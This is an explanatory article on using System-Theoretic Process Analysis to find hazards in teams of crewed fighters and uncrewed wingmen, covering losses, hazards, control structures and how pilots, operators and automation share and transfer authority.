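# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis for teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles

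## Mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and safety as a problem of control

A crewed-uncrewed team is a group of vehicles, some with people aboard and some without, that carry out one task under the joint control of people and software. The vehicles can be aircraft, ships or lorries, though air forces run the most prominent programmes. In hazard analysis, analysts look for ways a system could cause death, injury or destruction before it does. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is based on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which accidents come from inadequate control and not only from broken parts. STPA suits mixed teams because several people and programs may steer the same aircraft within a minute of each other, and it is not always clear which of them is in charge.

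### Who takes part

The US Air Force's uncrewed partner is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), or "loyal wingman". According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), it is a jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft that flies alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35, extends their sensors and weapons, and takes on risk that pilots would otherwise face.

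The pilot of the crewed aircraft flies it and gives orders to the uncrewed one. A remote operator, on the ground or aboard another aircraft, may watch the uncrewed aircraft and take it over. The uncrewed aircraft's automation converts orders into turns, climbs and weapon releases. Another person may direct the mission. *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) describes an Australian trial in which an MQ-28A Ghost Bat got its orders from the crew of an E-7A airborne command aircraft and its target data from an F/A-18F fighter.

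In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*, Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, conceded that someone at a workstation aboard an E-7 might give some of the direction in such an arrangement, but she also warned against splitting the leadership of a formation. These two remarks are in tension, and Penney thought that only experiments with real flights and crews would settle the matter.

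How much a person does for each uncrewed aircraft varies widely. Operators of China's GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, sit in a command cabin and control the entire flight, down to the aircraft's attitude, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone*. By contrast, an F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A, one of the American CCAs, in October 2026 gave high-level directives that software on the drone interpreted and carried out (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Engineers distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves every action, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and intervenes when necessary. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* classes a 2025 F-22 demonstration as "on the loop".

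The pressure towards supervision comes largely from the number of drones per pilot. Penney argued that one pilot per drone would not meet the Air Force's needs, and New Atlas reports a plan for 1,000 CCAs for 500 crewed fighters, or two per fighter. The pilot in the October flight directed only one YFQ-44A, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so the flight did not test that ratio.

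A person flying one aircraft sees the result of each input almost at once and corrects it, whereas a supervisor of several receives periodic summaries of each one's state and works through software that makes some decisions itself. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, a conference talk (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), gives an example in which an automated fleet controller proposes courses of action for a group of uncrewed aircraft and an operator approves them. The operator may approve a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. One possible cause, which does not arise when a person flies a single aircraft by hand, is that the fleet controller revises its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing them.

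### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The same talk listed aviation concepts that call for team-like interaction, including drone swarms, single-pilot airliners and crewed-uncrewed teaming, and said that none had been fielded. Even in 2023, whether that was true depended on the definition of a team. Osborn's *Air War Breakthrough* puts the US Army at the forefront of crewed-uncrewed teaming years earlier, because Apache helicopter crews could view live drone feeds. But viewing a feed involves little teamwork, and Kopeikin and colleagues had in mind controllers who coordinate, share authority or hand it over.

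Two air forces have since gone further by putting uncrewed combat aircraft into service. China announced in November 2025 that the GJ-11 was in service, and released film of it flying in formation with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan hails Kızılelma drone as it enters service*, Türkiye announced on 19 November 2026 that the Kızılelma, an uncrewed fighter, had joined its inventory. Three are in active service.

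Neither case is much evidence of a working team. According to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's article *Chiny stworzyły drona stealth do niszczenia obrony przeciwlotniczej Tajwanu i Indii*, the GJ-11's level of autonomy and the number deployed remain secret, and in the one live-fire trial that Chinese television described, a human made the decision to use the weapon. The Kızılelma flew autonomously in formation with M-346 trainer jets in March 2026, which Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* calls a step toward joint operations.

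The American programme is more open and not yet operational. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two types, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A (prototypes have a Y prefix), and it wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. In July its Experimental Operations Unit flew YFQ-44As alongside crewed aircraft. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) mostly describes the servicing, refuelling and weapons loading in that exercise. On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised air combat tactics with Shield AI software. The company did not disclose how many took part or which models they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*. A YFQ-42A has also fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at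 a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

Four CCAs then went to Florida to practise with crewed fighters as part of a large force in the Emerald Flag exercise. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise* quotes an officer of the experimental unit as saying in September that the unit had not yet done this "for real". Australia expects to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028.

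So the 2023 claim is out of date if it means that no air force has an uncrewed combat aircraft in service that flies with crewed ones. But nothing on the public record yet contradicts it if it means that no air force routinely operates a team in which pilots and automation pass authority back and forth. Analysis therefore still has some room to affect design. The US Air Force has yet to name the primary supplier of autonomy software for its first batch and plans to do so by summer 2027, Military Times reports. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) recommend starting the analysis while a system is still a concept, when changes cost little.

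### The control loop

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is based on the premise that safety is an emergent property, one that arises only from how a system's components behave together. For example, if two aircraft must stay at least 150 metres apart, inspecting either aircraft alone will not reveal the distance between them. Someone or something has to maintain that separation as they move. In STAMP, the 150-metre minimum is a safety constraint, and whatever enforces it is a controller.

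An autopilot that holds a set altitude is one of the simplest examples of a control loop. The autopilot is the controller, and the airframe is the process it controls. The autopilot moves the elevator (a control action) and receives height and pitch readings from sensors (feedback). It uses this feedback to update its process model, which represents the state of the process, including height, speed and weight. In a machine, the process model is a set of stored or computed values, while in a person it is a mental model. The controller also has a control algorithm, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on the model. If the model is wrong, a controller with a good algorithm will still choose wrong actions until feedback corrects the model.

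On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A in the CCA programme crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, which the company corrected with a software change. In STAMP's terms, the autopilot had a wrong process model, because its values for weight and centre of gravity did not match the real aircraft. This is an interpretation, since the company's statement does not use STAMP's terms or explain how the miscalculation arose.

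The control loops form a hierarchy. The wingman's automation is a controller when it moves the elevator, and part of the controlled process when a pilot orders it to turn. The pilot may in turn take orders from a mission commander. Each controller has a model of the same situation, built from different feedback, so the models may disagree. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control. This can happen because a sensor breaks or an elevator jams, but also because a command was wrong for the moment, feedback never arrived, or no controller was responsible for enforcing a constraint.

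### A collision with nothing broken

Suppose a fighter flies with an uncrewed wingman 300 metres below it and a little behind. The wingman's software gets the fighter's position only from messages that the fighter transmits. If no message arrives for ten seconds, the software makes the wingman climb 300 metres, where its radio reaches further, and hold its course and speed. The mission plan requires the pilot to switch off the transmitter near enemy radar so as not to give the fighter away. Ten seconds after the pilot does this, the wingman starts to climb to the fighter's altitude. The pilot, who thinks it is still 300 metres below, slows down, and the wingman hits the fighter from behind.

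The transmitter worked, the software met its requirements, and the pilot kept to the plan. The problem arose because both process models became inaccurate when the messages stopped. The software's model still showed the fighter at its old speed, and the pilot still believed the wingman was at its old height. Each rule is sensible by itself, but neither covers keeping the two aircraft apart.

Leveson and Thomas collect real cases of this kind. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust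 reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

One could reasonably say that the Navy software failed, since a rule that can send a live missile at a friendly aircraft is a bad rule. But calling it a failure does not help engineers find a remedy. They usually guard against failure with better or duplicate parts, and a second, identical computer would have launched the same missile.

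Two widely used methods tend to miss such accidents. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component of a system could fail and records the effect. For the wingman's radio link, the analyst would enter "loss of signal" and list the climb as the protection against it, so the table would show the manoeuvre that causes the collision as a safeguard. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with the accident, works down through AND and OR gates to the basic failures that could produce it, and combines their probabilities. But the events that matter here, a pilot slowing down and a wingman climbing as designed, are not failures and have no failure rates. An analyst who has already thought of the radio silence can add it to the tree, but the procedure does little to help the analyst think of it.

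Leveson and Thomas trace the gap to an assumption behind both methods, that the parts of a system can be studied separately and the results added up. This works when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, have no feedback loops among them, and interact in ways that can be examined pair by pair. They accept that older electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough. A mixed team does not, because the pilot bases each order on what the wingman has just done, and the wingman then acts on that order. Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every comparison STPA has found everything the older methods found and much more. Because they developed STPA themselves, this claim needs to be checked against measured comparisons.

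### From the model to the analysis

STPA turns the model into a procedure of four steps:

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses that the stakeholders will not accept and the hazards, which are system states that lead to those losses under worst-case environmental conditions.
2. They model the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers with their control actions and feedback, arranged by who directs whom.
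3. They identify unsafe control actions by asking of each action in what context it would lead to a hazard if a controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or kept it up for the wrong length of time.
4. They identify loss scenarios, which are accounts of the causes by which an unsafe action comes about and leads to a hazard.

In the third step, analysts have a fair chance of finding the hypothetical collision during design. They have to say when a climb would be hazardous, not just when the climb mechanism might break, so they have good reason to consider a fighter overhead with its transmitter off. But each question in that step concerns one controller's action, and the collision resulted from the actions of two controllers. Kopeikin and colleagues thought that standard STPA needed more guidance for systems in which several controllers work together, and set out to extend it.

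Such an analysis must distinguish authority, control responsibility and accountability, which ordinary speech runs together. Authority is the permission and technical means to issue a given control action. Control responsibility is the duty, assigned in the control structure, to keep a particular safety constraint satisfied. Accountability is having to answer for an outcome, legally or morally. In the invented collision, the software had the authority to climb and the pilot had the authority to slow down. Nobody had control responsibility for the distance between the two aircraft while the transmitter was off, but a board of inquiry might still hold the pilot accountable.

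## Setting the losses and hazards and drawing the control structure

STPA's later findings depend on the lists and the diagram from its first two steps. Step 3 covers only the control actions in the diagram, and it counts an action as unsafe only if it leads to a listed hazard. Leveson and Thomas therefore treat the lists and the diagram as drafts, which analysts correct when a later step shows that something is missing. The steps have changed little since 2018, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies them to how people might lose control of AI systems.

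In an imaginary example, one pilot flies a crewed lead aircraft with two uncrewed wingmen, A and B. The team has to photograph a defended harbour during a twenty-minute window and send the pictures home. A ground operator watches both wingmen over a satellite link and can take over the steering of either. The mission plan lets the pilot switch off the lead's transmitter near the harbour. The air force regards the wingmen as expendable.

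### Losses when a vehicle is expendable

To identify the losses, Leveson and Thomas recommend that analysts ask each stakeholder what they value and turn each answer into its opposite. These losses can go well beyond death and injury to include, in their examples, a failed mission, leaked information and dissatisfied customers.

"Expendable" is less simple than it sounds. A commander who accepts that the enemy may shoot down a wingman over the harbour probably does not accept that it may hit a hillside on the way there. The analysts could write the loss as "destruction of a wingman by anything except enemy fire", but that puts a cause into the loss, and Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes so early. Two cleaner options remain. The analysts can list the destruction of a wingman and rank it low, or they can leave it out and put the exclusion on record. The illustrative team takes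 the second option and has three losses:

- L-1: Death or injury of a person.
- L-2: Destruction of, or serious damage to, the lead aircraft.
- L-3: Mission failure, meaning that no usable pictures of the harbour reach the ground.

A wingman that breaks up over a village still counts as a loss under L-1, but one that falls into the sea after sending its pictures does not. If the air force is uncomfortable with that result, the wingmen are less expendable than it said, and the list needs a fourth entry.

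Whether damage to an aircraft counts as a loss also depends on the setting. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test named Have Leash, in which a neural network steers a wingman into formation with a crewed lead. The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft but has a pilot aboard. The paper includes aircraft damage among its five losses because the test aircraft are one of a kind and very expensive to replace.

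Mission failure is another of the five losses. Without it, a team that never takes off would count as the safest. Hobbs and colleagues also include it because pilots must fly again after a failed test, which exposes them to the risk a second time. One of their requirements is that the software guarding against collisions should intervene only when necessary, which would be hard to justify if only injury and damage counted as losses. The stakeholders can rank the losses, so mission failure need not carry the same weight as death. Since the analysts trace every later finding to one or more losses, the ranking carries over to the findings.

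### Where the system ends

Hazards should depend only on things that engineers can control, although losses can also depend on things they cannot, such as the wind that carries a toxic cloud towards a town. Leveson and Thomas therefore draw the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. The illustrative team's environment includes the weather, the harbour's defences and passing civil aircraft. The ground station is part of the system because somebody designs its displays and procedures.

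People further from the aircraft are harder to place in the control structure. In the invented collision described earlier, the mission plan required radio silence. If analysts put the planner outside the boundary, they cannot make the planner responsible for checking what a wingman does when the signal stops. Much the same applies to developers. General Atomics dealt with the miscalculation behind the YFQ-42A crash by changing the software, so a developer also controls the aircraft, on a cycle of weeks or months.

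Including everyone would make the diagram unreadable. Hobbs and colleagues left out the outside agencies that their ground station deals with because they were mainly interested in the neural network and its safeguards. In the illustrative case, the analysts leave the commander and the developers outside the boundary and record the assumptions that the plan is fixed before take-off and that nobody changes the software in flight. If either assumption is false, they have to move the boundary.

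A safety pilot is part of the test system only. In Have Leash this person backs up the collision avoidance, takes control whenever other traffic comes close, and takes over if the protective software fails. On an aircraft with nobody aboard, each of these duties must be reassigned. During the test, an engineer aboard the wingman also selects its tasks on the lead's behalf, whereas in operations the lead would command it directly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe their analysis as a subset of what an operational system would require.

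### Wording the hazards

Leveson and Thomas build each hazard from the system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses. For the illustrative team this gives:

- H-1: An aircraft of the team is less than 150 metres from another aircraft [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-2: An aircraft of the team is outside its assigned airspace [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-3: The team is unable to deliver pictures of the harbour within the window [L-3].

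A real analysis would need to list more hazards. Hobbs and colleagues list six, including loss of control of an aircraft and manoeuvres violent enough to hurt the pilot or overstress the airframe. Leveson and Thomas suggest merging hazards once the list grows past seven to ten.

H-1 needs a numerical distance because a hazard must be a state that the system should never enter. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly, and "wingman flies close to the lead" is not one because formations are meant to fly close together. "Wingman is at an unsafe distance" is also inadequate because it doesn't specify which distances are unsafe.

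Many other candidate hazards are causes. "Lost satellite link" and "distracted operator" each name one component or person, and an analyst who starts from them tends to overlook other routes to the same collision. When Hobbs and colleagues interviewed stakeholders, they sometimes found it hard to tell hazards from causes, so they asked whether each suggestion could lead to a hazard already on the list. They put fourteen suggestions on a separate list of causes, including the loss of satellite positioning and a wingman manoeuvre that the flight lead did not expect.

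Their hazard table links the separation hazard to injury and damage but not to mission failure, although a mid-air collision would surely end the mission. Leveson and Thomas do make that link in their own version. Without it, ranking the hazards by their losses would place this one too low. Their sixth hazard is that the aircraft "does not execute planned operations". Read literally, this counts a sensible detour around traffic as a hazard, even when the aircraft still collects all its data. H-3 above avoids this problem by referring to the result instead of the plan.

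Some conditions are harmful only if they last. A wingman may be fine if it crosses the lead's jet wash quickly but may lose control if it stays there. For such cases, Hobbs and colleagues wrote four "soft safety constraints", desirable conditions that the software does not strictly enforce. One would keep the wingman 50 feet away from the lead's flight path over the past 60 seconds.

Each hazard, turned round, gives a safety constraint:

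- SC-1: Every aircraft of the team must stay at least 150 metres from every other aircraft.
- SC-2: Every aircraft of the team must stay inside its assigned airspace.
- SC-3: The team must be able to deliver pictures of the harbour within the window.
- SC-4: If two aircraft come within 150 metres of each other, the team must detect this and move them apart.

SC-4 follows a second pattern from Leveson and Thomas, for constraints that limit the harm once a hazard has occurred. None of the four constraints mentions a device, because it is still undecided whether a pilot, an operator or a program will enforce them, and naming a collision-avoidance system now would rule out alternatives.

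Whoever enforces SC-1 must know the closing speed as well as the distance between the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues subtract the minimum separation from that distance and require that the result never fall below zero. A wingman exactly at the minimum and closing fast still meets this condition, but no command can stop it from breaking the condition a moment later. They therefore confine the aircraft to a smaller set of states, from each of which some available command can still keep it safe. In the simplest case, a wingman that closes at speed *v* and can decelerate at a rate *a* needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) of distance. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 250 metres. Added to the 150-metre minimum, this means the wingman must start to slow down 400 metres from the lead.

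### An uncrewed wingman in eight phases

*Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019), a master's thesis at MIT, analysed a real proposal of this kind. The Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to develop an uncrewed aircraft that would fly as wingman, a role traditionally filled by fighter pilots. The analysis covered security as well as safety. Robertson was concerned that an enemy who obtained imagery or communications could defeat the mission and prepare a counterattack. By that standard the illustrative list of losses is too short, because a wingman that comes down in the harbour with its memory intact would not count as a loss to the air force.

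Robertson started from a concept of operations with eight mission phases and considered two missions, reconnaissance and air-to-air combat. Hobbs and three co-authors had published an earlier version in 2018 without specifying a mission. According to Hobbs and colleagues, both studies used a single control diagram for the whole system and derived the safety requirements from causal scenarios.

Dividing a mission into phases gives the analysts contexts for step 3, since an order to "return to base" may be harmless on the way out but harmful over the target. A single diagram has the drawback of showing every link that exists in any phase, even if it is missing in others. For example, the illustrative team's diagram includes the lead's position broadcast, which may be absent near the harbour, so the analysts have to note this next to the arrow.

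Above all, Robertson wanted each requirement to trace back to a hazard and a loss. Robertson shared Leveson's objection to the older methods, but Leveson was Robertson's adviser, so their agreement is not independent support. The hazards proved reusable, since Hobbs and colleagues modelled their first three, which cover separation, loss of control and leaving the permitted airspace, on Robertson's thesis and two earlier studies.

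### From responsibilities to feedback

Analysts derive the control structure from the safety constraints. They break each constraint down into control responsibilities and assign each one to a controller. They then work out which control actions the controller needs, what information it needs to choose among them, and which feedback would keep that information accurate. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect whether the aircraft is skidding, which requires feedback on wheel speeds.

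Feedback comes last because analysts who begin with the sensors already on the aircraft will find a use for each of them and may never notice that one is missing. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, offers a quick check from control theory: every controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. In the earlier invented collision, the wingman's software had lost its way to observe the system's state ten seconds before it climbed.

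In the diagram, control actions run downwards, feedback runs upwards, and sideways arrows carry other information between controllers of similar rank. In a team, it can be hard to tell control actions from other information. A wingman may turn when the lead broadcasts its position, but the broadcast is not an order. Leveson and Thomas point out that pilots who declare an emergency also trigger a response from air traffic control without having any authority over it. They describe control as involving a purposeful decision to achieve a goal and usually some supervision of whoever carries it out. A downward arrow shows only that the design provides a way to send an order, not that the order will be obeyed.

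They add that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results, because an order wrongly drawn as feedback will come up in step 4 if not in step 3. This may be too optimistic for teams, because a later search for unsafe combinations of control actions will leave out any order drawn as feedback.

### Wiring, voices and "the autonomy"

Leveson and Thomas would draw an order to an uncrewed aircraft as one arrow, even though it may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. Engineers used to block diagrams tend to draw this equipment instead. The arrow's label should give the content of the order, such as "return to base", and not the name of the radio or a vague word like "command". The analysts consider the hardware in step 4, when they ask why an order failed to arrive. Leaving it out until then lets them start the analysis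 before anyone has chosen a radio.

Too much detail about the data also causes problems. Hobbs and colleagues examined the lead's position report to the wingman one variable at a time, and most variables produced the same pair of unsafe actions and the same block of requirements. They call the result fairly repetitive, and the copying introduced errors. For example, if the lead finds an unreasonable value for its remaining fuel, it is required to report an invalid orientation rate.

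Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a functional diagram does not normally show physical proximity. This omission matters more for a formation than for most systems, because the lead's jet wash can upset a wingman even when no message has passed between them. The analysts therefore have to keep track of such effects in the hazards and in what each controller must believe.

Voice links are easy to forget because they need no new equipment and appear in no software specification. Hobbs and colleagues include speech in all nine of the links they list among the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft, though they mark it only as possible for other aircraft. They treat speech like any other signal. Unnecessary talk from the lead can distract both pilots and block necessary information, while silence about a danger leaves the wingman unaware of it. Seven of their requirements concern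 voice between lead and wingman.

The mistake that probably does most damage in a mixed team is to draw a single box called "the autonomy". Have Leash has four components where that box would be:

1. The neural network proposes pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands.
2. A filter, which they call run time assurance, checks the commands against the minimum separation and a geofence, a virtual boundary around the test area. It passes safe commands on and replaces unsafe ones with the closest safe alternative.
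3. A control selector sends the airframe either the filtered commands or those of the safety pilot.
4. An envelope monitor tells the selector which source to use. It switches to the pilot on request, or when quantities such as airspeed or angle of attack go beyond set limits.

Drawing the components separately lets an analyst see how they may conflict. Suppose the filter commands a hard turn to avoid the lead, and the turn exceeds one of the envelope monitor's limits. The monitor then hands control to the safety pilot mid-manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to stay within the monitor's limits but do not specify how much margin it needs. They also require that someone tell the safety pilot that the filter does not enforce the soft constraints. Neither point would probably come up if the components were drawn as a single box. Thomas's (2024) slides on flight testing likewise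 put the remote operator, the autonomous controller and the physical aircraft on three levels, and list the remote pilot's own switch separately from an automatic trip that disables the software.

Hobbs and colleagues added six signals inside the wingman as a result of working through the diagram. One shows the pilot and the engineer which source the selector is using. The paper calls all six signals feedback, although two carry settings from the crew to the filter and the network. Another requirement is for the filter's fault warning to reach the pilot over a channel that, in the paper's table, runs from the pilot to the filter. This is probably a numbering slip, but a reviewer can catch such errors by following each responsibility along its arrows.

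### The illustrative team's control structure

The lead pilot and the ground operator are side by side at the top of the control structure, because neither can give the other orders. The pilot flies the lead aircraft and sends tasks to the wingmen, such as "photograph the east quay". The operator sets each wingman's airspace limits and can take over its steering.

Each wingman has two controllers. A planner turns the task and the limits into a route, and a separation monitor either passes the route to the autopilot or replaces it with an avoiding manoeuvre. When the operator takes over, the steering commands bypass both controllers and go to the autopilot. The autopilot and the airframe count as one controlled process, which keeps the model small. Each wingman reports to both the pilot and the operator its position, fuel, progress and faults, and who is steering it. Sideways arrows show the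 voice link between pilot and operator and the position broadcasts among the three aircraft.

| Controller | Control responsibility | Control actions | What it must believe correctly | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead pilot | R-1: Keep the lead inside its airspace and 150 metres from both wingmen [SC-1, SC-2, SC-4] | Steer the lead | Where the wingmen are and where they will go next | Cockpit display, eyesight, operator's voice |
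| Lead pilot | R-2: Divide the harbour between the wingmen so that the pictures arrive in time [SC-3] | Assign, change or cancel a task | What each wingman has photographed and how much fuel it has | Progress and fuel reports |
| Ground operator | R-3: Keep each wingman's airspace limits up to date [SC-2] | Send new limits | Which airspace is open and which limits each wingman is using | Airspace notices, confirmation from the wingman |
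| Ground operator | R-4: Steer a wingman whose planner has failed, inside its airspace and 150 metres from other aircraft [SC-1, SC-2, SC-4] | Take over, steer, hand back | Whether the planner works, who is steering, where the other aircraft are | Fault and steering reports, positions of all three aircraft |
| Planner, one per wingman | R-5: Choose a route that completes the task inside the limits [SC-2, SC-3] | Send a route | The current task and limits, its own position and fuel | Orders from pilot and operator, navigation and fuel sensors |
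| Separation monitor, one per wingman | R-6: Keep the wingman 150 metres from other aircraft [SC-1, SC-4] | Pass on the route or replace it | Positions and closing speeds of nearby aircraft | Position broadcasts |

Leveson and Thomas recommend reviewing the responsibilities for gaps and conflicts before step 3, and this table has several. The separation monitor gets the lead's position only from the lead's broadcasts, which the plan allows the pilot to stop, so the monitor cannot fulfil R-6 near the harbour. The operator has the same problem with R-4 unless the pilot gives the lead's position by voice, which the plan presumably forbids too.

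The responsibilities also leave a gap for civil aircraft. SC-1 covers every other aircraft, but R-1 covers only the wingmen, so nobody is responsible for keeping the lead away from a stray light aircraft. R-6 does cover aircraft from outside the team, but the monitor will not detect one that has no transmitter. Hobbs and colleagues faced the same possibility over the test range at Edwards Air Force Base, where private pilots may legally fly in some areas without contacting the test team. They made the safety pilot responsible for avoiding these aircraft, but the wingmen in this example have no safety pilot.

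The pilot and the operator can also give a planner conflicting orders. If the pilot assigns the east quay just after the operator has closed the airspace above it, R-5 requires a route that does not exist, and the table does not specify which order takes precedence. The arrows show that both people may direct a wingman, but not how they share or hand over that authority.

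## Describing how controllers share, transfer and change authority

In the harbour team, who may send which order changes during the flight, but the control diagram does not show who has that authority at a given minute.

One remedy would be to draw a separate diagram for each situation. Each wingman can be under its own planner's control, under the ground operator's control, or shot down, so two wingmen have nine possible arrangements. The lead's transmitter can be on or off, which doubles the total to eighteen. Even eighteen diagrams would leave out the changes between situations, such as the two seconds when the operator believes a takeover has worked but the planner is still steering.

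Kopeikin and colleagues argued in a 2023 talk that STAMP did not fully define interactions of this kind. They noted that in today's simpler systems a person sets the goal, supervises and intervenes, while the automation controls only the aircraft. Members of a human team also settle roles among themselves, change who may do what, and depend on one another inside the same control loop. Researchers have modelled such teams for decades, but the speakers judged that this work concentrated on performance and gave analysts little guidance on safety. Older classifications, such as Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 levels of automation, which the talk lists, do not fill the gap either. Those levels grade how much of a task a machine does for a person, so they suit one person and one machine better than a team of a pilot, an operator and two planners.

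Their own framework uses seven structural dimensions to describe how an interaction between controllers is set up and nine collaborative control dynamics to describe what happens within it.

### Seven dimensions of structure

| Dimension | Possible values | The harbour team |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Human-human, human-machine, machine-machine | All three |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, or a mix | The pilot supervises the planners; pilot and operator are peers |
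| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Cooperative, sometimes with mixed motives |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Global on the way out, local near the harbour |
| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation), none (prediction) | Active until the lead goes silent |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed, but dynamic once the operator can take over |
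| Developmental origins | Co-designed, or "meet in field" | Not yet decided |

Several of these values hold only for part of the mission, so analysts need to fill in the table for each phase. When the lead stops transmitting, a wingman can still observe it with a suitable camera. Otherwise the wingman has to predict the lead's position, which the software did badly in the invented collision.

The term "adversarial" can apply within a team because controllers on the same side can want different things. The pilot may want one more pass over the east quay while the operator wants the wingman out before the airspace closes. Developmental origins matter because engineers who design two controllers together can agree on what each should do when the other stops communicating. The two American CCA types come from different companies, so whether a pair with one of each would count as co-designed depends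 on how much of their joint behaviour the Air Force specifies.

### Beliefs, coordination and loops that need two controllers

The talk presents each dynamic as a small labelled sketch of boxes and arrows, so the definitions below are interpretations of those sketches.

Cognitive alignment is the process by which controllers keep their process models consistent with one another. For example, the pilot, the operator and planner A all need to have the same model of who is steering wingman A. Their models can be consistent and still be wrong.

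Controllers coordinate laterally when neither directs the other. The pilot and the operator might agree by voice that the lead will turn left before the operator turns wingman A right. The talk's worked example is ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The units on two converging aircraft exchange messages so that they do not both tell their crews to climb.

Coordination concerns controllers' actions, while alignment concerns their beliefs, and a team can have one without the other. Two controllers with the same correct picture of the airspace may still turn their vehicles towards each other. The pilot and the operator can also carry out an agreed pair of turns perfectly while one of them is mistaken about wingman A's height.

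In mutually closing control loops, controllers depend on one another to complete a loop. Suppose the operator is steering wingman A by satellite and the wingman's camera has failed. The lead pilot can see the wingman and calls out its position, and the operator steers by those calls. The pilot supplies the feedback and the operator supplies the control action, so the loop fails if either stops.

### Shared, transferred and dynamic authority

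A single takeover can involve all three of these dynamics, which makes them easy to confuse.

Shared authority means two or more controllers may act on the same process at the same time, with the same or different commands. On the way to the harbour, planner A receives tasks from the pilot and airspace limits from the operator, and its route depends on both. This differs from a mutually closed loop because neither person needs the other's help to send a command.

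In a transfer of authority, the authority to issue a command passes from one controller to another. For example, when the operator takes over wingman A, the authority to choose its flight path passes from planner A to the operator.

With dynamic authority, what a controller may do changes with the phase or the situation, without a handover. For example, a mission plan might let each planner pick its own next target only during the twenty-minute window, with the pilot able to overrule it throughout the window.

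A table of who can issue each command in each phase helps to distinguish sharing, transferring and changing authority. The last column assumes that the lead is transmitting again.

| Command for wingman A | On the way out | In the window, lead silent | While the operator steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose or change the task | Lead pilot | Planner A; the pilot has permission but no means | Lead pilot, without effect |
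| Set the airspace limits | Ground operator | Ground operator | Ground operator, without effect |
| Choose the flight path | Planner A | Planner A | Ground operator |
| Replace an unsafe route | Separation monitor A | Separation monitor A | Nobody |

In the "way out" column, the pilot and the operator share authority over planner A because both direct it. The flight-path row shows a transfer of authority from planner to operator. In the task row, the planner gains authority based on the clock alone, and would gain it even if the pilot were still transmitting. The pilot therefore transfers nothing, although the change looks like a transfer.

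The table also shows two problems. First, bypassing the separation monitor removes wingman A's automatic protection just when its planner has failed, so the operator has to use a satellite link to keep it clear of other aircraft. Second, the pilot can still send a task to planner A, and if the planner acknowledges it, the pilot may believe the wingman is on its way to the east quay.

Real flight tests include transfers of authority. MIT's *2024 STAMP Workshop Program (Virtual)* lists a talk by Ryan Bowers of the US Air Force about an uncrewed aircraft whose control passed between a human, a conventional autopilot and a trained neural network during one sortie, while at least one crewed chase aircraft observed it. Either the human or the software can start such a transfer. In Thomas's flight-test example, the remote pilot can disable the software at any time, and the software disables itself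 if the aircraft exceeds set limits. A pilot who disables the software is presumably ready to fly, but may be looking elsewhere when the software disables itself.

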